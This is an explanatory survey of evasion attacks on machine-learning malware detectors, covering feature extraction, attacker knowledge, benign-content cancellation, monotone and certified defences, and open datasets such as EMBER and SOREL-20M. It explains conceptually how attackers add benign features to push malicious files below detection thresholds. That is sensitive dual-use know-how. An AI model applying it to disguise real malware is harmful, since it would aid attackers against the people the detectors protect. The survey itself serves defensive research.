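# Adversarial Robustness of Machine-Learning Malware Classifiers and the Role of Open Benchmarks

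## How malware classifiers work and what it means to evade one

Malware is software written to do harm, such as stealing passwords or encrypting a disk for ransom. A malware classifier, also called a detector, is a trained model that scores a file for maliciousness and flags it when the score passes a threshold. In an evasion attack, an attacker changes a malicious file to lower its score while keeping the program working as intended. Researchers have studied these attacks for about twenty years, often using public datasets and reference models, and both defenders and attackers can learn from the published work.

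### From signatures to learned models

Antivirus products long relied on signatures, hand-written rules that match a known file or a small family of related ones. According to *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* (Raff, Barker and colleagues, 2017), these rules are so specific that they usually miss new malware even when it works the same way as old malware, and millions of new samples appear every day. A machine-learning classifier instead learns from examples which combinations of properties separate malicious files from clean ones. It can then score a file that no analyst has looked at, provided the file resembles those in the training data. *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018), the paper behind a widely used open dataset, traces machine-learning detectors for Windows programs back to at least 2001.

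Antivirus products added learned models but kept their signatures. VirusTotal scans submitted files with about 70 antivirus products, which *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) describes as a mixture of signatures, heuristics and machine learning. A product may therefore still detect a file that evades its model.

Most research on evasion concerns static analysis, which judges a program from its contents without running it. Dynamic analysis runs the program in a closed environment and records what it does. Raff and colleagues note that dynamic analysis needs a lot of computing power, that some malware detects the environment and avoids doing anything malicious there, and that the environment may not match the machine the malware targets. Static analysis needs less computing power and can stop a file before it executes. However, static analysis can never be perfect, because no procedure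 can decide for every possible program whether it is malicious.

### One file, from bytes to verdict

A Windows program on disk follows the Portable Executable format. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of Windows malware detectors, describes the format's main parts as headers with metadata, a table of sections, and the sections themselves, which hold the compiled code, the initial data and resources such as icons.

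The first step is extraction, in which Anderson and Roth's code turns each program into a list of 2,351 numbers. Some come from parsing the file format: the size of the file, fields in the headers, the libraries and functions that the program imports, and the size and entropy of each section (entropy is roughly how random its bytes look). Others, such as the count of each byte value or statistics on the readable text, need no parsing. Function names cannot go directly into a fixed-length list, so the code hashes them into a fixed number of bins, and two different names sometimes share a bin.

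The list then goes to the model, in this case a set of gradient-boosted decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features and outputs a number. The sum of these numbers is the file's score. Training builds the trees one after another, each to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Anderson and Roth used 100 trees with 31 end points each. With a threshold of 0.871, above which a file is flagged, the model flagged about 93% of the malicious files in their test set and fewer than 0.1% of the clean ones.

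MalConv, the network that Raff and colleagues introduced, reads around two million raw bytes of a file instead of using hand-built features. It replaces each byte with a short list of numbers learned in training, because a byte's numerical value means little by itself. Then 128 filters, which are small pattern detectors, pass over the file in windows of 500 bytes, and the network keeps only each filter's strongest response. The last stage turns these maxima into a probability that the file is malware, and *Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2018) uses 0.5 as the cut-off. Keeping the maximum suits programs because their parts can appear in almost any order, and the malicious part may be a small piece of an otherwise ordinary file, which an average would obscure.

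When Anderson and Roth trained MalConv on the files behind their own dataset, it detected slightly less malware than the decision trees. MalConv caught 92.2% against the trees' 93.0% with under 0.1% of clean files flagged, and 97.3% against 98.2% with under 1% flagged. It took ten days to train on two graphics processors, while the trees took three hours. Neither model's results are very impressive, because the dataset counted a file as malicious only if more than 40 antivirus vendors had already reported it, and Anderson and Roth themselves call it relatively easy. *Bytes to Threats* (2026) describes how raw-byte detectors have since moved towards transformers, the architecture behind large language models.

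An Android malware classifier usually takes a different kind of input. Drebin, a feature extractor used in many detectors, lists what it finds in an app as text strings, including the permissions the app requests and the system functions it calls. The order of the strings carries no information and their number varies from app to app, so Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, treat the result as a set. To get an input of fixed length, researchers choose a vocabulary from the training data, often 10,000 strings, and record a 1 for each string the app contains and a 0 for each it lacks. This discards every string outside the vocabulary. In a four-year collection of Google Play apps, Herzog and colleagues found that such a vocabulary kept a median of 28% of an app's strings in the training year. They also found that 85% of the distinct strings in the later test period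 had never occurred in the training year.

### Why thresholds are strict

A detector's false positive rate is the share of clean files that it wrongly flags. Nearly all files on an ordinary computer are clean, so even a low rate produces many false alarms. If a company's machines hold 100,000 clean files, a rate of 1% gives 1,000 false alarms, and a rate of 0.1% gives 100.

If the same machines also hold 100 malicious files, a detector with the detection rates of Anderson and Roth's trees catches about 98 of them at a 1% false-positive rate. It raises about 1,100 alarms in total, so fewer than one in ten is real. At a 0.1% rate, it catches about 93 and raises about 193 alarms, so nearly half are real. The lower rate means about five more missed files but about 900 fewer false alarms. According to Joyce and colleagues, many detection tasks need a false-positive rate below 0.1%. Academic comparisons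 often allow a higher one; Ponte and colleagues, for example, calibrate most of their models to 1%.

A detection rate means little without the false positive rate. Raff and colleagues reported that MalConv, trained on two million files, reached 94.0% and 90.9% balanced accuracy on two test sets (balanced accuracy gives clean and malicious files equal weight). Those figures don't show how much malware it would detect at a false positive rate that a company could accept. A small test set also makes the false positive rate hard to estimate. With 1,000 clean files, a rate of 0.1% is one false positive, and a second would double the estimate.

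A higher detection threshold makes a classifier easier to evade, because an attacker doesn't have to lower a malicious file's score as much to get it below the threshold.

### What an evasion attacker knows and may change

An evasion attack alters a malicious file so that a trained classifier labels it benign while the file still works. Poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data, is a separate problem. Evasion also excludes malware that the classifier misses even though no one altered it to avoid detection, so the evasion rate counts only files that the classifier detected before they were altered.

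Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which they first presented in 2013, wrote the attacker's task as an optimisation problem that later work took over. Let x₀ stand for the features of the original malicious file and g(x) for the score that the classifier gives to any features x. The attacker looks for the x that makes g(x) as small as possible, subject to

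d(x, x₀) ≤ d_max

where d measures how much has changed and d_max is the budget. If the features are counts and the attacker can only add content, one more condition applies: no feature may fall below its value in x₀. An attack under that condition is an additive attack. The attacker aims for the lowest score within reach because a defender could catch a file that only just passes by moving the threshold a little.

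How well the attacker can solve this problem depends on what he or she knows about the target.

| The attacker knows | What this makes possible |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the target | Educated guesses, or alterations that fool some other model and may also fool this one (transfer) |
| The features and the type of model | Training a substitute on similar files and attacking that |
| The target's answers to submitted files | Trying alterations and keeping those that help |
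| The weights | Calculating which changes lower the score most |

An attack is usually called white-box if the attacker knows the model's weights and black-box if the attacker can only submit files and see the results, but usage varies. *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2018) classifies attacks on a model that returns its score as white-box, while Ponte and colleagues call the same access black-box, so readers comparing evasion rates need to check what access the attacker had. A score shows the attacker that a change helped even when the file is still flagged. Deployed products often return only a verdict, which gives no such hint until the file passes.

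A test may limit how much of a file's content the attacker can change, whether the attacker can remove any of it, and how many files the attacker can submit. White-box tests with loose limits suit a defender who wants to know the worst case, but they do not by themselves show that a criminal without the model's weights could achieve the same results.

### The altered file must still run

Much of the research on fooling classifiers concerns images, where any small change to the pixels yields another valid image and the attack works if a person notices nothing. Malware is harder to alter because a wrong byte can stop a program from loading or make it crash. Bytes are also categorical data without a defined metric, as *Adversarial EXEmples* (2020) points out, so a byte cannot be changed "slightly"; 100 is no closer in meaning to 101 than to 7. But the attacker has more freedom in the size of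 the change, which need not be small because nobody inspects a program's bytes the way people look at a photograph. Ponte and colleagues test detectors against attacks that range from negligible edits to the injection of whole megabytes.

Researchers therefore distinguish feature space, the numbers that a model computes with, from problem space, the real files that must still run. An attack in feature space edits the numbers directly and can result in a list that no working program would produce. Features depend on one another (any added content changes both the size of a file and its byte counts), and hashing puts several names in one bin, so there is often no clear way to turn the edited numbers back into a file. Herzog and colleagues treat feature-space results as a theoretical upper bound on what an attacker can achieve. A detector that withstands every feature change within some limit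 also withstands every real file whose features stay within that limit, but a detector that fails in feature space may or may not fail against real files.

Herzog and colleagues adopt four conditions for problem-space attacks from earlier work by Pierazzi and colleagues. The study must state which transformations the attacker can use, the malware must keep its function, the result must be plausible, and the change must survive the defender's preprocessing. Adding content is the easiest way to preserve function because it removes nothing the malware needs, so many studies consider only additive attacks. Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can also remove or disguise content. This limits the guarantee provided by a monotone model, whose score can never fall when someone adds features.

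### Origins in spam filtering

Dalvi and colleagues studied the evasion of spam filters in 2004, a decade before researchers showed that tiny changes to images mislead deep networks. Many accounts date the study of such attacks to the 2014 work, which Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, call a misconception. Dalvi and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the filter completely. In 2005 Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, rejected that assumption as unrealistic and asked how an attacker could learn enough about a filter to attack it. They studied the same question that year in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, using filters they had trained on 500,000 messages from Hotmail users.

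Both kinds of filter in that study add up a weight for each word in a message and block the message when the sum passes a threshold. In a naive Bayes filter the weight of a word w is

log [ P(w | spam) / P(w | legitimate) ]

so a word that is commoner in honest mail has a negative weight. Enough "good words" of this kind pull the sum below the threshold, although every suspicious word is still in the message. Random dictionary words backfired, since spammers had already overused them. But an attacker with no access to the filter could get half of the blocked spam past naive Bayes with 112 well-chosen words, and past a maximum entropy filter (a form of logistic regression) with 149. Test messages made the attack far cheaper. About 4,000 of them cut the number of words for the maximum entropy filter to 20, and about 69,000 cut it to 9.

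The maximum entropy filter missed 31% fewer spam messages than naive Bayes on unaltered mail, but an attacker who could query the filter needed fewer words to evade it. Accuracy on ordinary test data therefore does not measure resistance to attack. Lowd and Meek allowed a lenient false positive rate of 10%, and when they briefly tried a stricter 5%, the filters became easier to evade. Frequent retraining was the only remedy they found effective. They called this result preliminary, and their test favoured retraining because it used the same kinds of attack that the filters had been retrained on.

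Biggio and colleagues also tested evasion on malware, using 500 malicious and 500 clean PDF documents, each represented by counts of about 100 structural keywords. Their simulated attacker could only raise the counts, because removing an object from a PDF without corrupting the file is hard. With the false positive rate at 0.5%, five to ten additions almost always got a malicious document past a linear support vector machine, a classifier that sums weights much as the spam filters do. An attacker who lacked the weights and trained a substitute on only 100 documents did nearly as well. The study was small, but *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) credits it with the first demonstration that non-linear malware detectors are vulnerable too.

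Neural networks at first looked much more robust than the support vector machines, largely because the attack searched poorly. It used gradient descent to lower the score, but the networks' score was flat over wide regions, so for most documents the search stopped almost where it began. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that moved the altered documents towards the clean ones in their data, the networks became far easier to evade.

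## What theory says about when added content can hide malware

Biggio and colleagues let their attacker edit a list of numbers within a budget. A real attacker edits a program, which has to keep working afterwards. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, restated the optimisation problem for this case. Let z be the malicious program, T a sequence of changes to it, φ the procedure that turns a file into features, and g the detector's score. The attacker looks for the T that makes

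g(φ(T(z)))

as small as possible. The four constraints that Herzog and colleagues later adopted limit the choice of T:

- Available transformations. T may contain only changes that the attacker can make automatically.
- Preserved semantics. No procedure can check for every possible program that its function is unchanged, so Pierazzi and colleagues define this through a set of tests on which both versions must behave alike.
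- Plausibility. The altered program must look like an ordinary one to a person who inspects it. Checking this usually takes human judgement.
- Robustness to preprocessing. The changes must survive any cleaning that the defender does before the model sees the file. Formally, A(T(z)) = T(z) for every cleaning step A.

An attack that ignores one of these constraints may not work outside the laboratory. Pierazzi and colleagues cite an earlier Android attack that only added entries to an app's manifest, the file that declares its permissions and components. The app kept working, but a defender could detect and remove the unused permissions before classification.

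Changes to a real program also have side effects. An added function call needs valid parameters and perhaps further imports, which add more features. If x is the original feature list and δ is the change the attacker wanted, the altered file has the features x + δ + η, where η is the side effects. These can raise or lower the score, and the attacker usually can't predict them, so attacks on real files rely heavily on trial and error.

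A defender can still reason about feature values alone, because Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an attack on a real file exists only if an attack exists in feature space under constraints that describe how real changes affect the features. Those constraints must allow for side effects. A proof of robustness that relies on the assumption that added text changes only the text features fails for a detector that also uses file size.

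### How benign content cancels malicious content

Consider a detector that starts at −1, adds a weight for each feature it finds in a file, and flags the file if the total is at least 0. A malicious program has two suspicious features, worth +2.0 and +1.5, so its score is

−1 + 2.0 + 1.5 = 2.5

and the detector flags it. The attacker now adds five features that are common in clean software and have a weight of −0.6 each. The score becomes

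2.5 − (5 × 0.6) = −0.5

and the file passes, although both suspicious features are still there. Four additions would have left the score at 0.1, just enough for detection.

The good-word attack on spam filters worked the same way, and detectors with many more features are not safer. In *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) trained a linear model that gave non-zero weights to about 67,000 short byte sequences. Adding the 41 sequences weighted most strongly toward benign was enough to get every malicious file past the model.

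Neural networks are more complicated, but many also start with a sum. If the input is a list of ones and zeros that records which features a file has, the first layer adds up one column of weights for each feature present. Herzog and colleagues describe two ways an attacker can exploit this. Added features can cancel the evidence in a unit that responds to malicious features by pushing its sum below zero, so the unit passes nothing to later layers. Added features can also each contribute a little to a unit that favours a benign verdict, until that unit outweighs the malicious ones. Herzog and colleagues observed the cancellation in DeepDrebin, an Android detector of this type, where the activity of malware-indicating units fell from 28% to 13% under attack.

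Decision trees test features one at a time instead of summing them. A tree can still output a lower number when a benign feature is present, so added content can lower a tree model's score too.

### Why additions cannot lower a monotone score

A score is monotone if it never falls when a file gains features. Let S be the set of features in a malicious file, A any set of features that the attacker adds, and τ the detection threshold. If the detector flags the original file, then g(S) ≥ τ. Monotonicity gives

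g(S ∪ A) ≥ g(S) ≥ τ

so the detector flags the altered file too. The proof places no limit on the size of A. It also makes no assumption about what the attacker knows, so it holds even if the attacker has the model's weights and can submit as many files as he or she likes.

The simplest monotone model is a weighted sum without negative weights. In the example above, the lowest weight that training could give the five benign features would be zero instead of −0.6, so adding them could not lower the malicious file's score. Fleshman and colleagues explain that benign features still have some influence during training because they help set the starting value (the −1 in the example), which determines how much malicious evidence the model needs before it flags a file.

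For the proof to apply to real files, the feature extraction must be monotone as well. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, write P ≤ P′ if the attacker can turn program P into program P′ with the changes available. They then need two properties:

if P ≤ P′, then φ(P) ≤ φ(P′)

if φ(P) ≤ φ(P′), then g(φ(P)) ≤ g(φ(P′))

If an attacker's changes never reduce any feature value, and the classifier's score never falls when feature values rise, then those changes cannot lower the score.

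Common features often lack the first property. Suppose a model uses the share of a file's bytes that have a certain value, and 100 of a file's 1,000 bytes have it. If an attacker adds 1,000 bytes with other values, the share drops from 10% to 5%, even though the attacker removed nothing. If a high share counted as evidence of malware, even a monotone model would now give a lower score. The features that Anderson and Roth published with the EMBER dataset include such proportions. Gimenez and colleagues trained monotone decision trees on EMBER features and tested them with eight attacks on 200 malicious files. The trees withstood all eight attacks on only 73.5% of the files, about the same as ordinary trees (75%). Gimenez and colleagues also picked 40 features that an attacker without the source code would find hard to reduce. With those features, the monotone trees withstood every attack.

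A neural network's implementation details can also break the guarantee. Fleshman and colleagues trained MalConv, the network that reads raw bytes, with non-negative weights and attacked it by adding content to 1,000 malicious files. In theory no file should have evaded it, but 0.6% did. MalConv pads short files with a special value, and the network had learned to treat this padding as slightly malicious, probably because the malicious files in its training data were shorter on average. Added content replaced some of the padding and so removed a little of the evidence that the file was malicious. Random bytes had the same effect as carefully chosen ones.

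Fleshman and colleagues suggest setting the padding's internal representation to zero so that it carries no evidence. *Mal2GCN* (2021), which applies non-negative weights to a different kind of network, traces the problem to MalConv's embedding layer, the table that translates each byte into learned numbers. The table's entries have no natural order, so replacing one byte with another can lower the network's inputs even if every entry is non-negative. Zeroing the padding should work for appended content if the whole table is non-negative, because each appended byte then replaces a zero and so can't lower the inputs. It doesn't help against bytes that the attacker changes in place.

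The output stage matters too. Some networks compute one number m for "malicious" and another number b for "benign" and convert them into a probability with the softmax function:

P(malicious) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − m))

Even if all the weights are non-negative, added content can lower the probability by raising b faster than m. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (Gibert, Le and colleagues, 2024) reports that the non-negative MalConv supplied for a public evasion competition had this fault.

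### Keeping only the strongest evidence

Making every weight non-negative restricts what a network can learn. MalSets, the Android detector that Herzog and colleagues built, needs the restriction only in its last stage. An encoder first turns each text string from the app into a list of numbers, one string at a time. The model then keeps the largest value in each position across all the strings, which is called max-pooling. If r(S) stands for the resulting list, adding a set of strings A gives

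r(S ∪ A) = max(r(S), r(A)) ≥ r(S)

in every position. The original strings keep their values because the encoder never looks at two strings together, so an addition can raise a maximum but cannot lower one. The last stage, or head, is a weighted sum with non-negative weights. It is monotone, and so is the final score. The encoder itself can be any network at all.

Max-pooling needs a monotone head to give this guarantee. Suppose the maxima for a malicious app are 3 and 1, and the attacker adds strings whose maxima are 0.5 and 2. The pooled list changes from (3, 1) to (3, 2). With head weights of 1 and 0.5, the score rises from 3.5 to 4. With head weights of 1 and −2, it falls from 1 to −1, so the app passes as benign if the threshold is 0. The malicious evidence in the first position is unchanged, but the second maximum now outweighs it because its weight is negative. MalConv in its usual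 form has the same weakness because it also keeps maxima but does not restrict the weights that follow.

A sum can replace the maximum if the encoder never outputs a negative number, because added content then still cannot lower the pooled values. But many weak pieces of evidence can add up to as much as one strong piece, and the model has trouble telling the two cases apart, which hurts accuracy but doesn't affect the proof.

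### Whether a robust detector has to be monotone

Gimenez and colleagues also prove a result in the other direction, which Herzog and colleagues summarise as showing that monotonicity is necessary for robustness to additive attacks. This is true of the verdict but not of the score. A detector is robust to additions if no addition turns a malicious verdict into a benign one. If a malicious verdict is 1 and a benign one is 0, this means that the verdict never falls when a file gains content, so it is monotone.

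Added content can lower a malicious file's score without hiding the file. For example, a detector might give 10 points for a certain malicious feature, deduct one point for each benign feature up to a maximum of three, and flag files that score 5 or more. Additions can lower a malicious file's score from 10 to 7 but no further, so the detector is robust to them even though its score isn't monotone.

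Gimenez and colleagues claim that any robust detector can be rewritten as a monotone classifier on re-mapped features. One step of their proof assumes that additions never lower the score, which doesn't follow from their definition of robustness because that definition protects only the verdict. The argument works if it uses the verdict instead of the score. In principle, then, a defender who wants robustness loses nothing by using only monotone classifiers, as long as they can find the right features, but the proof gives no method for finding them.

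Gimenez and colleagues try to learn them from examples of attacks. Suppose an attacker can replace one system call with another that does the same job. The count of the first call falls by one and the count of the second rises by one, so neither count is safe to use in a monotone model. Their sum stays the same and is safe. Their framework, ERDALT, trains a linear layer L to find such combinations and puts a monotone network on top of it. If δ₁, δ₂ and so on are the changes in the features that the attacker's successive edits cause, then

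L(φ(P′)) − L(φ(P)) = L(δ₁) + L(δ₂) + …

because L is linear. Training pushes L(δ) to be at least zero for every known edit. If it succeeds, no combination of those edits can lower the inputs to the monotone network. The guarantee therefore extends to some substitutions as well as additions. But it requires a finite list of possible feature changes, all known during training, and it assumes that an edit changes the features in the same way whatever program it is applied to. Byte proportions violate that assumption, since 1,000 added bytes shift the proportions of a small file much more than those of a large one. Gimenez and colleagues accordingly describe ERDALT as empirically robust and do not call it certified.

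### The price of ignoring benign evidence

Suppose a detector flags a program with features S but clears one with S plus some benign features B. An attacker whose malware has features S can then add B to evade the detector. A detector that withstands all additions must therefore flag every program that contains all the features of a program it flags. Benign features that an attacker could add can no longer clear a file that would be flagged without them. This constraint follows from the definition of robustness to additions, so it applies to every architecture.

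A monotone classifier loses a lot of accuracy when malicious and clean programs share the same suspicious features. A remote-support tool, for example, may capture the screen and send data over the network, as spyware does, and differ from spyware mainly in what else it contains. An ordinary classifier can use that other content to recognize the tool as clean. A monotone classifier has to flag both programs or pass both, unless it can detect a feature in the spyware that the tool lacks.

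Better features can reduce the number of such conflicts. Herzog and colleagues estimate how often a benign app could contain everything the detector sees in a piece of malware. Their estimate was 32% of the malware in their data with a vocabulary of 10,000 strings, 14% with 100,000, and 3% when the model read every string. The measured loss of accuracy varies widely among monotone models.

Robustness on its own is easy to achieve, since a detector that flags every file is monotone and nobody can evade it. A robustness figure is informative only alongside the detection rate and the false positive rate on unaltered files.

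### Certificates from random noise

Monotone models protect against additions of any size but not against other changes. A second group of defences also covers replaced and deleted bytes, up to a fixed limit. These defences produce a certificate, which is a proof that no change within that limit can alter the model's classification of a given file.

Randomised smoothing runs a classifier on many noisy copies of a file and takes a majority vote. A certificate guarantees that edits within a given limit won't change the result, and the kind of noise determines which edits it covers. If the noise hides bytes but leaves them in position, the certificate covers only replaced bytes. *RS-Del* (Huang et al., 2023) deletes bytes at random instead, and its certificate also covers insertions and deletions. Its limit is an edit distance, the minimum number of single-byte edits needed to turn one file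 into another.

Random deletion can protect against inserted bytes, but only a small number of them. Suppose the defence deletes each byte with a probability of 99%, and the classifier flags every noisy copy of a certain malicious file. An attacker then inserts ten bytes. The chance that all ten are deleted from a noisy copy is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. When they are, the original file could have produced the same copy, so the classifier flags it. The classifier therefore still flags at least 90% of the copies, whatever the ten bytes were, and the majority verdict is still "malicious". With 100 inserted bytes, the chance that all are deleted falls to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, which no longer guarantees a majority. In this example, the guarantee holds for up to 68 inserted bytes.

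A higher deletion probability raises the limit but leaves the classifier with less of the file to judge. The certificate also has a small chance of being wrong, because a file has too many possible noisy copies to check and the defender must estimate the vote from a sample.

Gibert and colleagues report that random deletion achieved a certified accuracy of 91% at a limit of 128 bytes, meaning that for 91% of the test files the verdict was correct and no edit of up to 128 bytes could change it. They consider this guarantee too weak, because strong attacks usually alter thousands of bytes. However, a file without a certificate at that size isn't necessarily easy to disguise, because a missing certificate doesn't prove that a successful attack exists.

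### Certificates from chunk voting

The detector by Gibert and colleagues cuts a file into consecutive chunks of equal size and classifies each one separately, with a model trained on single chunks. It returns the verdict with more votes and treats a tie as malicious. It uses no random noise at inference time, and a file has few enough chunks to classify all of them, so the vote is exact and the certificate has no chance of statistical error.

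Suppose the chunks of a file produce nine votes for "malicious" and three for "benign". If the attacker rewrites two of the nine malicious chunks, at worst both votes change to "benign", leaving seven votes to five. Each changed vote reduces the lead by two, because one side loses a vote and the other gains it. An appended chunk reduces the lead by at most one, because the malicious votes stay the same.

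| What the attacker does | Malicious votes | Benign votes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | 3 | Malicious |
| Changes 2 chunks | 7 | 5 | Malicious |
| Changes 3 chunks | 6 | 6 | Malicious (tie) |
| Changes 4 chunks | 5 | 7 | Benign |
| Appends 6 benign chunks | 9 | 9 | Malicious (tie) |
| Appends 7 benign chunks | 9 | 10 | Benign |

In general, if Δ is the number of chunks that the attacker can affect, a malicious verdict is certain to survive if

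malicious votes ≥ benign votes + 2Δ for changed chunks

malicious votes ≥ benign votes + Δ for inserted chunks

To use the first rule, the defender has to convert the number of altered bytes into a number of chunks. A block of p altered bytes can touch at most ⌈p/z⌉ + 1 chunks of size z. The brackets mean rounding up, and the extra chunk allows for a block that crosses a boundary. With chunks of 500 bytes, a block of 400 altered bytes can touch two. Several separate blocks can reach the limit with fewer altered bytes, since each may cross a boundary. In the example, the lead of six votes protects against one such block but not two, which could touch four chunks.

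Content inserted in the middle of a file would shift everything after it and change the contents of all later chunks. Gibert and colleagues therefore first pad the file's headers and sections so that each fills a whole number of chunks. Inserted content then stays in its own chunks, and the votes on the original chunks don't change.

Chunk voting is itself a sum in which each malicious chunk counts +1 and each benign chunk −1, so added content can still cancel malicious content. The certificate only gives the amount of added content an attacker needs, which depends on how far malicious votes outnumber benign ones. This margin tends to be larger for a big file that looks malicious throughout. If the malicious part is a small piece of an otherwise ordinary program, most chunks may be classified as benign before anyone alters the file.

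Certificates are also hard to combine with a strict false positive rate. To reduce false alarms, a defender could require eight malicious votes out of twelve instead of a simple majority. Detection of the file with nine malicious votes would then be guaranteed if one chunk changed, but not if two did. Ponte and colleagues kept a simple majority for the certified detectors in their benchmark because a different rule might have interfered with the certificates.

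### Changes that these proofs do not cover

An attacker who can remove or disguise malicious content can defeat a monotone model. In the first example, removing the feature worth +1.5 lowers the score from 2.5 to 1.0, and removing both suspicious features lowers it to −1. The proof does not rule this out, and a monotone score can only stay the same or fall when a file loses features. Attackers can also use packing, which compresses or encrypts a program so that most of its contents are unreadable until it runs. Fleshman and colleagues exclude packed files from their claims and leave them to dynamic analysis.

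They argue that a monotone model is still worth having because it forces attackers to use more difficult methods. How much more difficult depends on the attacker. Gimenez and colleagues point out that removing an imported function requires access to the source code, which malware developers have but people who rent malware from them may not.

Certificates from smoothing and chunk voting cover rewritten content, but only up to their limits. Recompiling a program with different settings can change a large share of its bytes without changing what it does, which puts the result far outside a limit of 128 bytes. A limit in bytes measures an attacker's effort poorly, because an automatic tool can make a large change as easily as a small one.

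The proofs also assume that the detector still reads the original content after the attack. A detector that reads a file only up to a fixed length may violate this assumption, because added content can push original content past that limit. The guarantees cover only malware that the detector correctly flags before the attack.

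## Open datasets and reference models, from EMBER to EMBER2024

A proof can establish whether adding content to a file could ever lower a detector's score, but researchers need experiments to measure how much malware the detector catches, how many clean files it flags by mistake, and how often real alterations get past it. They can compare results properly only if they test on the same files, and until 2018 they had no large public collection that included clean programs.

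### Why malware researchers lacked shared data

Anderson and Roth describe three obstacles to open malware datasets. Copyright often protects clean programs, so researchers who collect them can't pass them on. Malicious programs circulate freely on sites such as VirusShare, but a large collection is dangerous if the people who have it don't know how to isolate it. Labeling is the third obstacle, because even a trained analyst may need a long time to decide whether a program is malicious. Antivirus products can do this automatically, but VirusTotal restricts publishing individual vendors' labels and prohibits users from sharing the files they download. The security company CrowdStrike took part in EMBER2024, the dataset by Joyce and colleagues, and named two more obstacles when presenting it: customers' privacy and the wish to hide defenders' capabilities from attackers.

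As a result, outsiders couldn't check many published claims. PE-Miner, a detector from 2009, was designed to catch more than 99% of malware with under 1% false positives. Its developers never published their clean files and kept some of the features secret, so no real comparison followed. Adobe released a classifier that used only seven features, but not its training data. When Anderson and Roth ran it on their own test files, it flagged 53% of the clean ones. Its clean training files had come largely from Windows itself, so it may have learned to tell Windows components from all other software. Its age may also have contributed, since it was several years old by then, but Anderson and Roth did not try to separate the two effects.

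### EMBER

Anderson and Roth, then at the security company Endgame, avoided these obstacles by publishing features instead of files. For each of 1.1 million Windows programs, EMBER gives a hash that identifies the file, the month the file first appeared, a label and eight groups of features. Nobody can run a feature list or rebuild a copyrighted program from it. The dataset includes only counts and statistics about the readable text inside programs, because the text itself could expose private information.

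EMBER's training set has 300,000 malicious, 300,000 clean and 300,000 unlabelled files. The test set has 100,000 malicious and 100,000 clean files from the last two months of 2017, after the training period. Anderson and Roth also released the trained decision trees as a reference model, along with the code that computes the features, so that others can add new files in the same format.

The trees slightly outperformed MalConv, with an AUC of 0.9991 against 0.9982, even though they were left at their default settings. AUC, the area under a curve that plots detection rate against false positive rate, is the probability that a model gives a random malicious file a higher score than a random clean one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Anderson and Roth could train MalConv only because they had the original files, which the release does not include.

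An AUC this close to 1 left later researchers little room to show an improvement. Anderson and Roth's team deliberately made the second edition, EMBER2018, harder. According to *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints* (2021), researchers can download EMBER2018's 1.1 terabytes of original files through VirusTotal, although large-scale access costs money.

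### SOREL-20M

In 2020, the security companies Sophos and ReversingLabs released SOREL-20M, a much larger dataset than EMBER. Harang and Rudd (2020) argue that EMBER was too small, since companies train on tens or hundreds of millions of files, and that it offered only ready-made features and a single yes-or-no label. SOREL-20M covers nearly 20 million Windows files from January 2017 to April 2019 and adds tags that describe what the malware does.

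Test set size matters most at low false positive rates. At a rate of 0.1%, EMBER's 100,000 clean test files yield 100 false positives, and chance could easily move that count by 10 in either direction. At a rate of one in 100,000, EMBER's test set would yield one false positive, while SOREL-20M's, with about 2.8 million clean files, would yield 28. Harang and Rudd found that three to four million files are enough to rank models reliably and to measure such low rates.

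SOREL-20M also includes 9.9 million actual malware files, which Harang and Rudd disarmed by changing each one so that it won't run. They withheld the clean files because of possible intellectual-property claims. A researcher who invents a new feature can therefore compute it for the malware but not for the clean files, and has to find clean programs elsewhere to measure false positives.

The release includes five neural networks and five sets of decision trees as reference models. Models of the same type differ only in the random numbers used during training, so researchers can see how much of a difference between two results could be due to chance.

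### EMBER2024 and its challenge set

Malware changes over time, and by 2025 the newest large dataset with both clean and malicious files was about six years old. Joyce and colleagues therefore built EMBER2024 with the makers of the original EMBER. It has 3.2 million files that first appeared on VirusTotal between September 2023 and December 2024, including 32-bit and 64-bit Windows programs, .NET programs, Android apps, Linux programs and PDF documents. It includes the same number of files from each week, half of them malicious, and leaves out near-duplicates within a week. The first 52 weeks are for training and the last 12 for testing.

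The dataset supports seven kinds of classification. Besides the basic label of malicious or clean, a file can have a label for its malware family (a group of programs that share code) and tags for behaviour, file properties, packing tool, exploited vulnerability and the group behind the attack.

Joyce and colleagues labelled a file malicious if at least five unrelated antivirus products detected it, and clean if none did in a new scan at least 30 days later. EMBER required more than 40 detections, so this much lower threshold includes less obvious malware. Even so, the reference model detected 94.5% of the malware in the test set at a 1% false positive rate.

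The challenge set is a separate collection of 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product on VirusTotal detected at first. At least 30 days later, enough products detected them for the files to count as malicious. Joyce and colleagues mixed these files with the test set's clean files and ran their models again. The table shows the results for models trained on one file type each.

| File type | AUC, ordinary test set | AUC, challenge set | PR AUC, challenge set | Malware in challenge test |
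|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows, 32-bit | 0.998 | 0.969 | 0.66 | 2% |
| Windows, 64-bit | 0.999 | 0.950 | 0.47 | 1% |
| .NET | 0.998 | 0.987 | 0.85 | 3% |
| Android | 0.987 | 0.910 | 0.24 | 1% |
| Linux | 0.993 | 0.931 | 0.60 | 11% |
| PDF | 0.991 | 0.907 | 0.78 | 12% |

PR AUC is the model's precision (the share of flagged files that are malicious) averaged over all detection rates. For the model trained on every file type, it fell from 0.997 on the ordinary test set to 0.57 on the challenge set. Part of this drop occurs because malware makes up half of the ordinary test set but only 2% of the challenge set, and precision falls when malware is rarer, regardless of how well it hides. PR AUC values for different file types are hard to compare for the same reason.

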